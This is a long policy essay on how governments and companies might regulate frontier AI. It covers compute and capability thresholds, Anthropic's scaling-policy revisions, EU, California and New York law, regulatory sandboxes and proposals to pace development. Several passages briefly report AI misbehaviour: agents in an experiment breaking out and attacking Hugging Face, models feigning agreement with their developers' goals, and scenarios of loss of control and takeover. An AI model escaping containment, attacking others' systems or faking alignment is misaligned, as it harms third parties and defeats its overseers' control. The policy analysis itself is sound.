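The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments will have time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories until owners had redesigned their buildings and work around electric motors, which took decades. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would also put many defences outside the model. A model that drafts a sales email has no way to detect that the sender is a fraudster, but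 an email filter may catch the fraud. They also think an AI system can be safe without perfect goals, since its operators can restrict its access, monitor it and cut it off.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control over AI a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its probability is above zero. They would rather make society more resilient than limit powerful AI to a few organizations, where a single failure could affect everyone.

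Slow adoption gives less protection against the harms of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them, and a criminal can start using a new tool faster than a hospital can. But the attack supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for monitoring and containment, since OpenAI had neglected the kind they recommend. The disagreement is then whether companies will take such measures if the law doesn't require them. MacCarthy and Beier doubt it, since a company that slows down to be careful could fall permanently behind its rivals.

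Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built in the near future. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for patience therefore depends on how far away strong AGI is.

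In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), the economist John Cochrane argued for patience on the grounds that people have never been good at foreseeing what a technology will do to society, and that governments dealt with the side effects of cars, aircraft and nuclear power as they gained experience of them. This is largely true of cars and aircraft, where each crash killed a limited number of people and taught engineers something. It is less true of leaded petrol, where the law took half a century to change, and learning from experience is no help with an accident that nobody survives. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of small accident Cochrane would expect people to learn from, as long as companies report such accidents.

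In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), Anthony Finkelstein, a British software engineer who writes as "prof serious", accepts safety codes and criminal penalties in engineering but objects to rules based on conjecture about abilities and effects that nobody can yet assess. He argues that such rules can prevent the experiments that would test the conjecture, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify them. They can also shape a young technology so deeply that repealing them later will not undo their effects.

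Finkelstein would instead set up an observatory with access to data and to reports of incidents and near misses, and with enough experts to interpret them. It would have a direct route to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a use. Evidence from tests and near misses would be enough for those bodies to act before anyone was harmed. This is less permissive than Thierer's later test because it allows intervention after a near miss, without waiting for a catastrophe.

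An observatory needs information that companies may not want to give. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, concluded after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports were not enough, and called for mandatory reporting and powers to investigate. Some people want strong evidence before any strict rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if governments know too little, their first rules should require companies to help produce that evidence. Finkelstein could accept this, because a reporting duty does not assume that any particular danger is real.

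The authorities might not react fast enough. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* gives examples of experts who underestimated exponential growth. Epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed Covid-19 as less common than flu, and the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power for more than a decade. An observatory might make the same mistake with AI. Even a quick regulator cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so the observation has to come before the decision to release them.

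### Where the line could go

A single default would work badly for either ordinary applications or frontier development. If a company uses an existing model to draft letters for hospitals, its customers will notice most mistakes, the courts can award them compensation, and the company can switch the product off. Requiring it to prove safety first would mostly prevent useful experiments. But a company that trains a more capable model than any used before could do harm that it can't pay for or undo, and it knows much more about the danger than anyone outside the company.

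Some prominent opponents of strict regulation have accepted part of this distinction. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, writes in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that policymakers may finally have abandoned denying catastrophic risk as a strategy. Ball reports that even Sacks, who dismissed the panic about AI, thinks models with new and dangerous abilities like those of Mythos need a staggered release. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further and called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do. That would amount to the strong precautionary principle, and it would be much stricter than the few weeks' delay that Sacks could accept.

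There are several ways to separate the two kinds of activity:

- **By danger.** OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* would concentrate on the gravest risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself.
- **By company.** Ball would regulate the companies that build frontier models rather than individual models, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. This would cover experiments like OpenAI's, which happen before there is a product.
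- **By stage.** MacCarthy and Beier want rules for the development process itself, including how companies run dangerous tests.

Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that the risks in industries that use AI matter as much as those of frontier models, and that developers cannot manage them alone. Aisle's test supports this, since even small, cheap models detected a serious flaw when given the relevant code. A strict default for new models would not stop criminals from using old ones. Better security and criminal enforcement are more promising ways to address that misuse.

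The frontier also moves. If the law defines it by a fixed level of ability or computing power, as some statutes do, small companies may reach that level within a year or two, when the danger may already be familiar. If the law covers only the newest models, a company could escape its duties because a rival had overtaken it. Strict rules for the leading companies could also protect them from competition. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes this part of its complaint that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated.

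The case for an exception is strongest for two activities. One is testing agents that could break out and attack other people's computers, where the 2026 incidents are direct evidence of harm and better containment costs little compared with training a model. The other is publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous ability that no open model yet has, because the release can't be undone. Companies could still build applications on existing models without permission, and researchers could still publish models whose abilities are already widely available.

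## Obligations that begin at a threshold

Lawmakers who want neither to license all AI nor to leave it unregulated usually set a threshold. Most AI stays legal by default, and extra duties begin once a model, a company or a use crosses a defined line. The threshold serves as a cheap first test of who must undergo a more expensive one. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them harmful, and a thorough evaluation costs $5 million. Evaluating every model would cost $5 billion. If a simple indicator picks out 50 models, including 9 of the harmful ones, evaluating only those would cost $250 million. Evaluating the other 950 to find the tenth harmful model would cost another $4.75 billion.

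To set up such a system, lawmakers have to choose an indicator, find a way to measure it, and decide what a company above the threshold must do and who judges whether it has complied.

### Four indicators and how they misfire

The most common indicator for frontier models is training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26.

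Compute is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year, a dangerous ability that first takes 10^26 operations will take less than 10^25 a little over two years later. Developers can also reduce the compute needed by training a small model on a large one's answers. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A compute threshold also covers large models that have no dangerous ability.

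Measured capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and the best tests are impractical. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment. Researchers would ask people without expertise to make and release a biological weapon, give only some of them an AI model, and compare the results. Since nobody can run that experiment, developers use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless microbe or exam questions in biology. Testers can underestimate a model if they give it poor prompts or too few tools, so Karnofsky wants experienced researchers to try hard to get its best performance. They can also overestimate a model if it has memorised the answers. Most tests are also easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably well short of the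 dangerous ability, but one that passes a biology exam may still be useless in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that duties begin when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the dangerous ability.

A threshold based on company size protects start-ups from costs they can't afford, but a small company can build a dangerous model. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell, so a revenue threshold would not have covered it.

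A threshold based on use, such as hiring or lending, applies where people would be harmed and covers small models as well as large ones. It works badly for general-purpose models, which have no fixed list of uses. It also works badly against criminals, who don't declare what they use a model for.

| Indicator | When it is known | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Before training | Efficient or specialised models | Large harmless models |
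| **Measured capability** | After training | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Models that only do well on tests |
| **Company size** | At any time | Well-funded companies with few sales | Careful large companies |
| **Type of use** | When someone plans a product | Misuse and unforeseen uses | Trivial tools in a listed field |

Lawmakers can combine indicators to reduce these errors. For example, they could use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which ones need stronger safeguards.

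### From a proposal to a company policy

A capability threshold is often part of an if-then commitment, a promise or rule that specific safeguards apply once a model shows a specific ability. In Karnofsky's main example, the commitment applies to a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do this must not release the model or even keep it.

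Karnofsky thought obligations that begin at a threshold could appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect the danger soon would get safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever come would expect to pay for little more than tests.

Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had similar policies by early 2026. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a threshold close to Karnofsky's example. It covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers (filters that block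 dangerous exchanges), limits on who may bypass them, and security for the weights. It first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic has loosened the policy several times:

- In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of testing well.
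- In May 2025, eight days before it switched on the protections, it decided that its security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and not from a few employees who might steal the weights.
- In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause training and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

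Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the February rewrite. Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace of development. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic does not yet match.

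Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But many people had understood the commitment as binding. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described it as binding.

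Some revision is reasonable. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that companies should release risk-management practices early and improve them, as they do with products. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as an automatic trigger for safeguards, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first chose was not dangerous enough to justify them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* is more pessimistic about how people's standards change, arguing that people in 2020 would have wanted a pause if an AI model feigned agreement with its developers' goals, which models have since done. When a company makes a revision that benefits it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or retreating from a commitment.

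Williams and Freund disliked the February changes at first but came to accept them, because they thought an honest weak promise was better than a strong one that Anthropic would not keep. Their argument is a fair defence of Anthropic, but it also suggests that voluntary thresholds can't replace law. If a company can't keep a strict promise because of its rivals, only a rule that also binds the rivals will solve this. Companies may still hold back without having promised to. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But nobody can plan on such decisions.

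### Who decides that a company has crossed the line

Another threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said its leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed.

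On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Acting on a forecast makes sense because the research that produces faster progress is over by the time that progress shows up in test results. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

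Under the policy, Anthropic responds to crossing this line mainly by doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and systematically testing its models' behaviour. It must also obtain an outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report on models above the line. It need not slow down unless one of the two conditions about its rivals applies.

The recommendations in Anthropic's policy also now ask developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, where earlier versions listed specific safeguards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and can encourage companies to tick boxes, while general principles adapt better but leave more room for dispute. It recommends that governments start mostly with principles and add rules as regulators learn, because safety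 methods are immature and developers know more about them than officials do. It also calls for regulators and third parties to oversee closely how companies apply the principles. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another company official usually decide whether the company's own risk assessment is good enough.

### What the law requires in December 2026

A company with a duty to disclose can release a model as long as it publishes or reports certain information, while one with a duty to obtain approval must wait until someone else approves the release. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring government approval before the release of a frontier model. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to an approval system than any of the main AI statutes do.

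The EU's AI Act uses two kinds of threshold, the first of which is based on use. Companies that sell AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or border control must show before the sale that their systems meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight. Most companies assess their own systems, but some products, including many medical devices, need a certificate from an outside body. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, largely because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Until then, most of these uses remain permitted by default under older laws.

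Under its second threshold, which is based on compute, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission and bears the burden of proof if it argues that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model, and the Commission has to start any enforcement case. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

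California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but it must show that the company broke the law, not just that a model is dangerous.

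SB 53 makes company frameworks enforceable but lets each company write its own. A company can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal obligations, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate the framework that California enforces.

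New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's, though New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws would be at risk under the White House's proposed federal framework, which would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

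The White House Accord of September 2026 has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but the six signatories agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract.

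| | Who is covered | Main duty | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, high-risk uses** (from December 2027) | Sellers of AI for listed purposes | Assess the system before sale | The company must show that it meets the requirements |
| **EU, systemic risk** | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The company must rebut the presumption of risk; the Commission must justify a restriction |
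| **SB 53** | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | The state must show a violation |
| **RAISE** (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | The state must show a violation |
| **White House Accord** | Six signatories | Hire auditors and set internal standards | Nobody has a legal burden |

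Disclosure can reveal failures that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic had promised to maintain such classifiers, and the public learned of the gap from the company's own report. But the disclosure came after the exposure, whereas an inspector who had to approve the safeguards first might have found the gap before it did any damage. Disclosure also protects people only if someone, such as a court, an insurer or a customer, acts on it.

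### Trials with a cap

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, limited in time and scale, in which the regulator relaxes some rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had them by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the British regulator normally considers three to six months long enough for a test. The AI Act requires EU member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Companies that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to other people.

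A sandbox limits the harm from wrongly allowing an AI system and from wrongly restricting one. Suppose a bank's AI system for deciding on loans wrongly rejects one applicant in ten. A six-month trial with 2,000 applicants would harm 200 people, while immediate use on 2 million would harm 200,000. If the system turns out to be fair, the restriction ends after six months instead of lasting indefinitely. The trial would also give the regulator figures that it couldn't get from a consultation. Some finance experts dismiss sandboxes as a way for a country to advertise that it welcomes innovation, and that may be true of some sandboxes.

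Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* gives a theoretical reason for a firm cap on such trials. In its model, a developer learns privately about a technology's dangers as it expands, and the regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how fast. The developer is more eager than the regulator to continue, for example because it would not pay for all the damage.

Suppose full use of a safe model is worth 10 to both the developer and society. A harmful model does 200 of damage, of which the developer would pay 50. The developer will want to expand use if the chance of harm is below 1 in 6, but expansion benefits society on average only if the chance is below 1 in 21. A trial without incident might lower the developer's estimate from 15 to 10 percent. The developer would still expand, even though a regulator with the same information would stop the expansion.

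The regulator could tax each further step of expansion, but it would have to set the tax without knowing what the developer will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under such a tax, what the developer learns might keep it just willing to continue, and society's losses could be unlimited. A hard cap stops the expansion whatever the developer believes. Below the cap, they recommend a fixed entry fee and no further tax, so that the developer responds fully to bad news. If the developer decides to stop because of such news, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too.

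A permanent cap would also hold back technologies that turn out to be safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the regulator move the cap, but only when its own beliefs change, because developers may have little incentive to report theirs truthfully. This gives regulators a strong reason to employ their own testers. The cap that protects best in the worst case may be too strict in ordinary cases. The approach also requires a regulator that can see how far the developer has gone.

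Kaivanto recommends sandboxes for specific applications but not for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in full. In the bank's trial, the regulator can count the reliable borrowers the system rejected and the unreliable ones it accepted. A six-month hospital trial of a general-purpose model might show how well it writes letters but would reveal little about whether it could help someone design a virus.

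### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" want lawmakers to regulate risks that researchers have demonstrated. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom similarly asked for rules based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. Requiring evidence is a sensible guard against choosing the wrong indicator. If legislators had set a compute threshold by conjecture in 2020, it would probably have been wrong by 2026.

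Companies may benefit from a lack of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compares some calls for more evidence to tobacco companies' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. SB 53 and RAISE largely follow its advice that the first rules should require companies to produce evidence. Both laws apply without a prior finding that a particular model is too dangerous to release.

The two sides may be closer than they seem. Several prominent supporters of evidence-based policy have proposed a "blueprint" that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to policy responses. The conditions could be demonstrated harms or specific model capabilities. The newsletter Transformer, which calls for governments to prevent the release of systems that could do serious damage, points out that this is very similar to an if-then commitment.

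Which kind of evidence should be enough remains in dispute. If lawmakers wait for demonstrated harm, someone has to get hurt first, which is tolerable for a biased hiring tool but not for a pandemic. If test results are enough, lawmakers can act earlier, but they will sometimes restrict a model that would have done no damage, because passing a biology test is much easier than making a weapon.

Evidence duties can also give a company a reason to test less thoroughly, if a worrying result leads to expensive safeguards. Anthropic's old policy similarly gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold. A law can weaken that incentive by requiring tests for every model above a compute line and having outsiders run them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes both testing and auditing. California and New York have so far enacted mainly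 the duty to inform. Neither law specifies what the state should do if a company reports that its own model is dangerous and releases it anyway.

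## Limits on the speed of development

A company that complies with a threshold law can still build its next model as fast as its computers allow. A speed limit, which supporters call pacing, would let development continue, but no faster than people can check that it is safe. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause, which halts progress and restarts it later. Under pacing, development goes faster when security and society's defences are stronger.

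### The theory of a speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* extends Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of capped trials to a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology. As in the earlier model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society, but it now learns by waiting as well as by expanding.

The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information. It sets that level as the company's limit and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose the limit for a new model is 1 million users in the first three months, and 10 million in the next three if there are no serious incidents. A company whose private tests went well would expand to those limits, while one whose tests went badly might stop at 200,000.

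Koh and Sanguanmoo's main theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company learns and however much it likes risk. In the worst case, the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, it expands to the limit, and society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway. A company that stays below the limit either has learned something worrying or wants to wait for more information. As with the cap on trials, the more cautious regulator would also have slowed down in that situation, so on average the company's extra knowledge can't make society worse off.

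The other theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. Some other rules give the same guarantee, but they in effect reward the company for expanding towards the limit. The regulator would later want to cancel those rewards, because without them a company with bad news would stop sooner. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon. This helps in practice because a government can't easily bind its successors to a policy they would regret.

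Both theorems assume that expansion is irreversible, which is truer of published weights than of a hosted model. They also assume that the regulator can see how far the company has expanded and can stop it at the limit. In the theorems' mathematical model, harm grows gradually with scale, so the results do not cover a danger that even a small trial could release in full, as in one version of the earlier two-period example.

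Waiting can also give researchers time to make a dangerous technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best rule in that case, as long as the danger does not become easier to fix as the technology expands. But their model doesn't estimate how much safer a month of delay would make the technology.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a government that makes two promises about AI. The first is to cap the chance of catastrophe in any month, where catastrophe means irreversibly losing control of AI. The second is to let no stage of development arrive more than a set number of months late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake.

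Gan's scenario begins with the first AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with most of the risk in the last three months. The scenario limits the combined risk from the three leading companies to about 5 percent a month, and its deadline leaves room for 12 months of delay.

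Without any safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Gan assumes that a developer could halve the danger about every three months by putting all its computing power into safety research, so reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would not be enough, and no policy could fulfill both promises.

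Gan proposes that the developer spend a year only on safety research, then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development that would have taken half of the developer's computers now takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. That level of productivity gives the results mentioned earlier, an 8 percent chance of catastrophe and a 13 percent loss to customers over five years.

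The policy would be harder to adopt than the 13 percent figure makes it sound. Customers would get no AI services for the first 30 months, and the loss looks small over five years only because the services become so much more valuable later. It is hard to imagine a government switching off every commercial AI service for that long. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning would be enough. Customers would then lose 4 percent of the five-year value, but about half of the value of the first two years.

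These results are only as reliable as their inputs, and most of the inputs, including the 75 percent figure, are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that outside risk assessors and a government cap would reduce that figure to about 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will fully protect people from much stronger ones, which may be optimistic.

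The model is more useful as a warning about badly designed speed limits. A 5 percent risk every month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, so a monthly ceiling alone does not keep the total risk low. Slowing down can even increase the risk, because a slower developer spends more months running dangerous models and still has to take every risky step to a stronger one. If safety research achieved nothing, making developers use older models for AI research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, so a speed limit needs a plan for using the extra time.

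### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify when those tools should be used to slow development.

A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the AI Futures Project:

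| Option | Example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary pause** | All computing power goes to serving customers | That nobody is improving frontier models |
| **Minimum shares of computing power** | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What the company uses its computers for |
| **Older models for AI research** | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models the researchers use |
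| **Limit on risk** | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

They would start with the pause, which is the simplest to enforce, and then move to either the minimum shares or the rule on older models. They think a limit on risk would be best if regulators could run it well, because a company could then advance whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But the risk estimates would be subjective, and a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them.

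By November the group had a more specific plan. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited figures on how they use their computing power, and move most of it away from research on more capable models. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on such research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

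Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) brought the idea to a much wider audience in September. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

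Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before AI reached critical levels of ability. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

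Gan's model supports that argument only under certain conditions. If early safety knowledge keeps its value, a year-long pause does the most good at the start. Waiting about nine months before pausing is better if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half the early knowledge becomes obsolete. Even then the gain is small, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30.

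In the November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and general pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future models, and a qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will start with 14 days. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, and that it has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

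These measures would provide much less time than Amodei asked for in September. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain and leave out Amodei's fifth principle, under which the government could block a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities. But they suggest that most of the slowdown Amodei wants would have to come from that power rather than the waiting period.

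### Cartels and incumbents

Rival companies that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from restricting supply together. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need the government's support. According to Constantin, Sacks refused an antitrust exemption on the grounds that the companies wanted one "so you can form a cartel".

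A statutory speed limit would avoid part of this problem because the companies would not have to reach an agreement. Depending on its design, it could still protect the leaders. If each company could use at most 15 percent of its computing power for research, a company with ten times its rival's computing power would still have ten times as much for research. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would instead slow the leader while others caught up.

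Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's own company is winning the race. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it does not show that a speed limit is a bad idea. Investors, at least, did not expect the November plan to hurt the company. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have thought the plan would cost the company little or would hold back competitors.

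### Rivals in China

The most common objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The extra year or two he hoped for in September could therefore use up the whole lead.

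Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important lead is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI does more of the research, extra computers act like extra researchers, so the United States could slow down now and still develop faster later. This depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China, and on how each country uses its computers. If China pooled its computing power while four American companies split the US total equally, each company would have only a little over twice as much as the Chinese project.

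Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and may steal American methods. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The argument is persuasive for companies that mostly follow others, but it would weaken as Chinese companies approached the frontier and had to make more discoveries of their own.

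Amodei also proposes tighter export controls to keep China behind, and rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. He would stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious about negotiating.

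They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. In Gan's scenario, staying under the ceiling by slowing down requires a delay of 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A speed limit in one country could make sense if the work takes a year but would be a poor plan if it takes a decade.

### Enforcement and open models

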